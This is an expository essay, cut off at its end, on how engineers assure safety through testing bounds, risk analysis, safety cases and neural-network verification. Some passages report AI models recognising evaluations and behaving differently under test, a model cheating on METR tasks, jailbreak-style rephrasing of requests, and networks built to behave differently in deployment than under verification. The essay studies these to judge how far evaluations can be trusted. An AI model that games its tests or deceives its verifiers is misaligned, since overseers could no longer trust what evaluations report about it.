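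By the 3/p formula, a stage of three million miles has at least a 95 percent chance of exposing any problem that occurs once per million miles or more often. A problem that occurs once per hundred million miles will probably not appear until the fleet has grown.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Suppose the owner of 1,000 two-pump cooling systems logs every pump failure. With 2,000 demands a year across all the systems and a failure probability of 0.01 per pump, one pump will fail while the other works about 40 times a year. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail only about once in five years. An investigator who finds that several of the 40 failures came from the same batch of bearings can have the batch replaced before it disables both pumps in one system. This works only if staff report failures that did no harm, which they are less likely to do if they expect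 punishment.

Investigation also makes each event more useful. When thousands of aircraft share a design, airlines that find a cracked part in one know where to look in all the others. The service record behind the FAA's probability targets includes decades of repairs prompted by such findings.

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers judge dangerous technologies, argues that civil aviation's reliability rests on long service with similar designs. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, so most of a new aircraft's design has already flown for millions of hours in an older one, and tests and calculations mainly have to cover the differences. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, experience with the earlier aircraft provides an initial belief in the new one's reliability that testing the new one could never provide.

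This account explains how we can know that airliners are safe even though nobody can test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in advance. It also implies that a new aircraft's safety depends on how much its designers have changed, which a calculated failure rate may not reflect. The lithium-ion aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013 had a low calculated failure rate, but airlines had little experience with them.

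### When past service is a poor guide

With the Airbus A320, airliners began to depend on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems whose safety can be checked, argues that many signs suggested this step was premature. It quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software. The authority still certified the aircraft. The A320 has since built up a long service record, but that evidence was not available when its first passengers flew.

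Even small changes can be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reinforcing one part of a structure can move the strain to a part not designed to carry it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A long record that spans many software updates therefore comes partly from versions no longer in use. Waymo is preparing a sixth-generation driving system for a new model of car, and the value of its 270 million miles as evidence about that combination depends on how much has changed.

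Even an unchanged system may be less reliable when it is put to a new use. Operating systems, for example, are much more reliable at some sites than at others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding each environment was. A driverless car that has done well on city streets still needs separate evidence of safety on motorways, where a mistake at high speed can do more damage.

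Learning from accidents is least useful when the accidents are rare and very large. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or 175 million hours, which a fleet of 5,000 airliners would fly in 12 years. Operators did learn from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but few people would accept a method that needs several more such accidents to complete the learning. Near misses can replace accidents as a source of lessons only if smaller events come before the worst accident, and there may be none before an accident caused by a rare tsunami.

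### Tests of AI models

The same bound applies to a language model. A developer who sends a model 30,000 harmful requests and sees it refuse every one can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, but only for requests like those. If users sent ten million such requests a day, that rate would allow up to 1,000 failures daily. People who want a harmful answer can rephrase their request until one version works, so their requests will differ from the developer's sample.

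A pump works the same way on a test bench as in a factory, but a capable AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

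Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 3,000 of 30,000 clean results then carry information about its behaviour in use. The developer can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, but usually does not know that the claim is weaker. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. Some researchers go further and argue that tests could never be enough for advanced AI.

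Scoring is another difficulty, because a model can pass a test by cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. More runs of the same kind would not close this gap, because it depends on what counts as a success.

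METR was measuring ability, but a safety test has the same weakness if a model can satisfy the scorer without doing what the developer wanted. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of test conditions differing from real use, but they help only if someone can tell from them when the model has failed.

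## How can proofs, failure models and tests support one claim?

A proof yields a theorem, a risk assessment yields a frequency, and a test yields a count of successes. To combine them, an assessor has to treat all three as evidence for one statement, such as "the cooling system fails on fewer than one demand in 500". The assessor also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning. For very strong safety claims, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than anything the analysis calculated.

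### When the doubt is larger than the estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means "the argument is sound", then

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst calculates a failure probability of one in a million. The analysis has a 1 percent chance of being seriously wrong, and if it is wrong, the system fails with probability 10 percent. Then

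P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

This is a thousand times the analyst's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller calculated figure would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. When the calculated probability is that small, the chance that the physics is wrong matters far more.

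Doubt about a model matters less when the failure probability it gives is not extremely small. The fault tree for the cooling system gave a failure probability of 0.0003. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it missed something as serious as the falling water level, which raised the true figure to 0.0103. The corrected probability is 0.0004, and few owners would change their plans because of that difference.

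The two added numbers also need evidence. For the chance that an argument is wrong, Ord and colleagues start with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of scientific papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. These figures show that careful people make mistakes far more often than once in a million, but we can infer little from them about any particular safety analysis.

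The track record of the analyst's own method would be better evidence. If 98 earlier analyses had all turned out to be sound, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule from the previous section would give a 1 percent chance that the next one is flawed. Probabilistic risk assessment has no such record. Reviewers found serious faults in the Reactor Safety Study, and the teams' estimates for one pipe at the ammonia plant differed by a factor of 20,000. So when an analysis gives a figure of one in a million, the chance that the analysis is flawed is probably higher than 1 percent.

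The chance of failure if the argument is wrong is harder to estimate, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, that relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived natural collisions. After the machine had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had not accounted for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. When they corrected the argument, the estimated risk was still below 10⁻¹² per year.

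Tests can limit this second number directly. If the system handles 30,000 realistic demands without failing, the 3/p bound puts its failure probability below about 0.0001, whether or not the analysis is sound. Using 0.0001 in place of the 10 percent gives

P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000002

The tests alone could never have shown a failure probability of one in a million, but they reduce the doubt to about the size of the estimate. They do this only if they could have exposed the mistake. A test bench that always kept the water jacket full would have missed the problem with the water level.

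Ord and colleagues argue that when a probability estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. They accept that some doubt will always remain, but a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce it. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence: black holes should evaporate, any that did not should keep their electric charge, and stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

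The formula is most useful for finding which number a safety claim depends on. It is easy to misuse as a forecast, because a critic can make any system look dangerous by assuming a large enough chance of error.

### Putting a probability on a proof

Theorems have no failure rate, so it is not obvious how to include them in this kind of calculation. Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on critical software. The "statistical" position is that reliability claims must rest on realistic testing or use, and the "perfectionist" position is that developers must give convincing evidence that the software has no defects. An assessor can connect the two by estimating the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults.

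Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show what such a probability can support. Let q be the chance that a program is fault-free, and f the chance that it fails on one demand if it is not. The chance that it survives n independent demands is

P(no failure in n demands) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. For example, two programs can both fail on one demand in 10,000 on average. The first certainly has faults and fails at that rate. The second has a 99 percent chance of being fault-free and otherwise fails on one demand in 100. Over 100,000 demands, the first has a 0.005 percent chance of never failing, and the second has a 99 percent chance. A good proof can therefore support claims about the whole life of a fleet, which testing cannot do.

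Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea to a safeguard with a backup. Littlewood had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

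Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can add separately.) If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If tests show that A fails on 0.001 of demands, and B has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.00001. This bound is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

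Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, A and B, to find the probability that both fail, because the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has a dangerous fault. They can do this because whether B has such a fault does not depend on the input, so A's failure on a particular demand does not change it. The product is valid if the assessor knows both probabilities.

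In practice the assessor does not know them, and doubts about one channel may spread to the other. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the plant well or badly:

| Developers' understanding | A fails on a demand | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Poor | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

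The averages for A and B are the same as before, but the bound is almost twice as high.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for anything that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes roughly C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, following a British limit on claims about common-cause failures in nuclear plants. This raises the total from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. With much better channels, the product could fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

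A 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London shows why C deserves attention. Two of the plane's engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge, but the one that did could not send commands. A separate device also measured the fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

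Another approach works even if the assessor's beliefs about A and B are not independent. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that A fails on fewer than 10⁻⁴ of demands, and 90 percent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". But by the formula of Ord and colleagues, the remaining 15 percent doubt has the largest effect on the overall failure probability, which would be about 0.15 if the system always failed in those cases.

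B's 0.01 is the least well-supported number in the example. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A machine-checked proof would not be enough to justify it, because all three verified prototypes that Fonseca and colleagues studied had bugs outside the protocols that had been proved correct. The figure is more believable for a channel that does little more than compare a temperature with a limit.

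### What a modest belief and a clean test can support

An assessor may have some reason, such as a proof, to trust a system before testing it, but no basis for a detailed probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only the belief that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the claim.

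Suppose the builder of the cooling controller designed it to fail on at most one demand in 100,000 and is 90 percent sure of having succeeded. The builder wants to be 95 percent sure that it fails on at most one in 10,000. Let θ = 0.9 be the initial belief, ε = 0.00001 the design target and p = 0.0001 the claim. After n demands without failure, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the lowest possible confidence as

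confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, a controller that meets the target only just meets it, and one that misses it fails slightly more often than the claim allows. A much worse controller would probably have failed during the test. Setting the confidence to 95 percent and solving for n gives:

| Belief before testing that the target is met | Demands without failure needed |
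|---|---|
| 10 percent | 57,000 |
| 50 percent | 33,000 |
| 90 percent | 8,300 |

The 3/p bound, which uses no prior belief, requires 30,000 tests, though the comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently. The belief saves testing only if the builder is at least 56 percent sure of it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. A developer that is 90 percent sure its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to claim that the cars drive at least as safely as people do. A developer that is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

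No amount of testing in this example supports a claim stricter than the design target, because the builder has stated no belief about anything below it. The builder also has to justify the 90 percent figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, but they say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

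A fully specified prior belief can make test results look like much stronger evidence than they are. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with an assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. This assessor needs 4,602 successes to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the assessor specifies only how much probability that belief assigns to each of three ranges, the number rises to 46,861. The first number is about a tenth of the second because it relies on details of the belief that no evidence supported.

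Salako and Muhammad also cite a result that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume the repair changed nothing than to follow the advice to start counting again. With the more cautious approach, the assessor with the fully specified belief would need 9,229 demands in total, instead of another 4,602 after the repair.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish between kinds of mistake. A monitor in a driverless car can brake when it does not need to or fail to brake when it should, and a log may record that the monitor made a mistake but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Some mistakes are also hard to recognise. If the car brakes and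 nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether it needed to brake.

Rushby and colleagues think aviation already combines belief and experience in roughly this way. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. But regulators need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports a claim about the next few months with a larger fleet. This account of certification is plausible, but Rushby and colleagues offered it as a theory to test and had not yet asked certifiers whether they found it convincing.

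### What goes into a safety case

Engineers can use a safety case to write down how the evidence fits together. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the argument typically has to show that the owner has identified the risks, controlled them and arranged to keep checking that the controls work. For the cooling system, a safety case might contain:

- a claim that in a ventilated room, with both pumps tested monthly, the system fails on fewer than one demand in 500
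- an argument that only the pumps, the valve or the controller can stop the water, and that their combined failure probability is low enough
- evidence for each step, such as pump failure records that include common causes, a proof that the program commands the pumps at every high reading, and tests of the whole system
- a list of doubts, such as whether the water can drop below the sensor, with the builder's response to each.

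Engineers call such doubts defeaters because any one of them, if correct, could defeat the argument. Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that requires defeaters to be addressed explicitly. Listing the defeaters makes it easier to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. Moving the sensor onto the machine settles the doubt about the water level. If nobody knows whether one mechanic services both pumps in the same way, that doubt stays open, and a reader can see that the figure for common-cause failure depends on it.

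### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, explained in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, but it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", according to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

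Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it could not show that a particular pipe was safe. The safety case was supposed to check the design separately, but the people who wrote it started from the flying record and mostly repeated what they already believed. An assessor who counted the record and the safety case as independent reasons for confidence would have counted the same reason twice.

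Haddon-Cave (2017) called the wider problem "paper safety". The faults he listed in military safety cases included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators and an assumption from the start that the system was safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would at least remind authors to look for danger, though people can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case.

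### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote in a paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper, called this a bold statement. The comparison cannot show whether safety cases work, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and Britain began to require offshore safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

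Comparing the same industry before and after it adopted safety cases would be fairer, but disasters are rare and other things change too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* in 1995, too soon for the rate of major accidents to show a clear effect. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* describes an evaluation of a programme that ran in nine British hospitals from 2011 to 2016. The safety case was one part of a larger method for finding and reducing risks, so even a clear improvement would not show how much the safety case contributed.

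The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail badly, but we can't tell from one accident how often safety cases prevent others. Until better studies exist, a reader can judge a safety case by whether the people who wrote it looked for signs that their assumptions were false. The table lists some of these signs.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes | What would reveal that an assumption is false |
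|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Combinations of the failures that analysts listed, and how often they should cause harm | The list is complete enough, the failure data fit the system, and the model includes shared causes | A near miss that matches no listed sequence, parts that fail together more often than predicted, or a second team with a very different result |
| Formal proof | Every input and state that the model allows | The specification is right, and the tools, hardware and surroundings behave as modelled | A deliberately broken program that still passes, a failed test of the complete system, or a sensor reading that the model rules out |
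| Testing and operating experience | The real system, including parts that nobody modelled, under the conditions that occurred | Future use resembles past use, the system has not changed in ways that matter, and someone notices the failures | Different failure rates at different sites, failures that come in clusters or follow an update, or hidden failures among the recorded successes |

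## What can be proved about a neural network?

A person wrote the cooling controller's rule, so an engineer can read it and see why the proof works. A neural network instead gets its behavior from training, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network gives good answers on examples. The finished network is still a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it.

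Most networks that people have verified consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces any other sum with 0. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

### The usual question

Verification tools nearly always answer a question of this form:

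for every input x in a region X, is the output f(x) in a set Y?

The commonest version is local robustness. An analyst takes an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, lets every pixel value change by up to ε, and asks whether the label could change. If f_c is the score of the correct class c, the property is

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

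A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale of 0 to 255, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible images. Testing can't cover them all, and an attacker needs only one that the network gets wrong.

A proof of local robustness covers only the chosen image and images very close to it. Proofs for ten thousand test images do not cover the next photograph the camera takes, unless it is almost identical to one of those images.

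### Why exact checking is hard

Once an analyst fixes which units are on or off, the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear equations and inequalities, can then quickly find an input that violates the property, if one exists. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, the same state explosion that limits model checking.

Clever methods skip most of the patterns, but probably no method can always do so, because a network can encode a notoriously hard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

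ReLU(r − p − q)

outputs 1 when r is true and p and q are false, which is the only way to violate this clause. It outputs 0 for every other combination of true and false. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network adds a penalty for each input, for example

p − ReLU(2p − 1)

which is 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is never negative, and it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. A tool that can prove "the output is always positive" has therefore proved that no choice of values satisfies the clauses.

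Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case.

A typical verification problem is easier than the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 100 test networks built from random logic formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all 100.

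### Bounds, splits and a network with one unit

A faster approach calculates bounds on the output instead of following every pattern. This is abstract interpretation applied to networks, and much depends on which bounds the tool uses. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1

When x is negative, y equals −x, and otherwise y is 0. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the aim is to prove that y is never negative.

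Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so it does not account for both containing the same x. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the tool computes that y lies between −1 and 2.

A zonotope keeps part of that connection. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In this example, x is the first unknown, e₁. ReLU bends at 0, so the tool replaces it with a band that contains the bend, e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where e₂ is a new unknown. Subtracting x gives y = 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₂/4, which lies between −0.5 and 1. This still doesn't prove the property, although *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes as a good trade-off between efficiency and expressivity.

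Other tools bound ReLU with straight lines whose slope they can adjust. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least ax, so y is at least (a − 1)x, whose smallest value is a − 1. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of 1 gives 0 and proves the property.

The remaining method is to split the problem at x = 0. On the left the unit is off, so y = −x, which is between 0 and 1. On the right the unit is on, so ReLU(x) is x and y = x − x = 0. (The tool has to cancel the two terms. If it went back to subtracting one interval from another, it would get −1 to 1 on the right and prove nothing.)

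| Method | Range calculated for y | Proves that y is never negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | No |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| Straight lines with the best slope | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Split at x = 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call methods that compute only bounds "incomplete". These methods scale well but can raise false alarms. Complete methods always reach the right answer given enough time, but they often don't have enough time on a large network.

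Branch and bound combines the two. The tool calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it splits the region, or splits one unit into its on and off cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It discards the parts it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample or it runs out of time.

The competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound and found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs, so the gap was much larger for proofs than for counterexamples. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because the winner also ran on a graphics processor and had been refined for years.

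### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units. Each network takes five numbers about the state of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

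In 2026 three tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A problem that once took days is now routine, though better hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner solved 3,164, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

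| Network | Parameters | What can change | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The wording of a sentence | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The state of the aircraft | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
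| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Every pixel | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a tool would succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the cases come from the tiny sentence classifiers. In several other benchmarks, the designers removed properties that were too easy to prove.

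Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network but only 62 percent of those for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The designers had already simplified the two vision transformers, which have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of images correctly.

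Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs of robustness for 35.5 percent.

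### When the verifier is wrong

A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer in the competition and earns 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, for an answer that was marked as wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool received 955 of the 1,135 penalties, mainly because of a late bug in how it wrote its counterexamples. The winner received one penalty. Vibecheck, which came second, received none, although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

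These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they can mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool claimed more than 123. ACT received full marks, and its proofs may all be correct. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

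Some benchmarks address this by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them, or by using logic formulas with known answers. It would be better for each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program could check, as proof assistants do. Most of the verifier's code would then no longer have to be trusted. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

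### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a correct proof usually concerns a network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the network in use rounds after every operation. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In the common 32-bit format, computers can't represent 16,777,217, so

(1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 = 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) = 1

Different chips and software libraries add the terms of a long sum in different orders. A verifier may therefore prove a property of a calculation that the deployed network never performs.

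Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound, meaning they had accepted properties that did not hold. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment than in the verifier's analysis. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output is computationally much harder than bounding the ideal network's.

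Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive, so their result does not show how often rounding would break a proof about an honestly trained network. For such a network, rounding is mostly a danger when the output is already close to the boundary. The result matters more to a buyer who relies on a proof because the network's supplier might be dishonest.

The competition has run into the same problem. Its rules used to allow a counterexample to violate the property's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample against tools that claimed a proof.

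### Properties that nobody can write down

A network can satisfy every property its developers proved and still fail at its task, because the task may have no precise definition. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the example of a module in a driverless car that distinguishes people from other objects. A specification would have to define which arrays of pixels show a person, and developers use a trained network largely because nobody can write that definition. Local robustness avoids the problem by requiring only that similar images get the same label, whether or not the label is right.

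Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving" is a precise requirement that does not mention pixels. But to prove it, engineers need a model of everything around the car, and in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A model that allows other drivers to do anything will produce so many imaginary crashes that the results are useless, while a narrower model may leave out something a real driver does. They propose working out which assumptions about the surroundings the proof needs and having the car check them as it drives. The car could then detect when its proof no longer applies, though they had achieved this only in simple cases.

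Some researchers use a second network to model the environment of the network they want to verify. In one competition benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one network with four inputs, so an engineer can state a property about positions on the taxiway rather than about pixels. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it excludes wet taxiways at night if the generator never learned to draw them.

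The regions can also be very small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, tools must prove that the robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 cases, which is a mathematical achievement but gives little reassurance about a robot that drives around a room.

### Statistical certificates

Developers can also accept a guarantee that holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty. Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, provide such guarantees through conformal prediction, and Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales better to large networks than its exact methods.

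The basic idea fits in a few lines. An analyst draws n inputs at random from a chosen distribution and gives each output a score for how close it came to violating the property. The next input, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so

P(the next score is worse than all n earlier ones) ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

With 999 samples, the chance is at most one in 1,000. This is an average over all the sets of samples the analyst might have drawn, and an unlucky set can make the risk look lower than it is. To be 95 percent confident of the same figure for the set actually drawn, the analyst needs about 3,000 samples, according to the 3/p rule for testing.

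The calculation needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a language model of any size. Suppose a developer draws 999 prompts at random from last month's traffic and has a grader score each answer for harmfulness. Another prompt drawn at random from the same traffic then has at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting an answer that the grader scores as worse than all 999, though that answer could be worse by any amount.

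A statistical certificate is closer to a careful test than to a proof. It applies only to the distribution that the analyst sampled, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail. An exact proof of robustness rules out every counterexample in its region, whereas a statistical certificate can be valid even when the region contains thousands of them, as long as random sampling rarely hits one. The certificate also can't be more reliable than the grader that judges the model's outputs.

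### How near the proofs come to large language models

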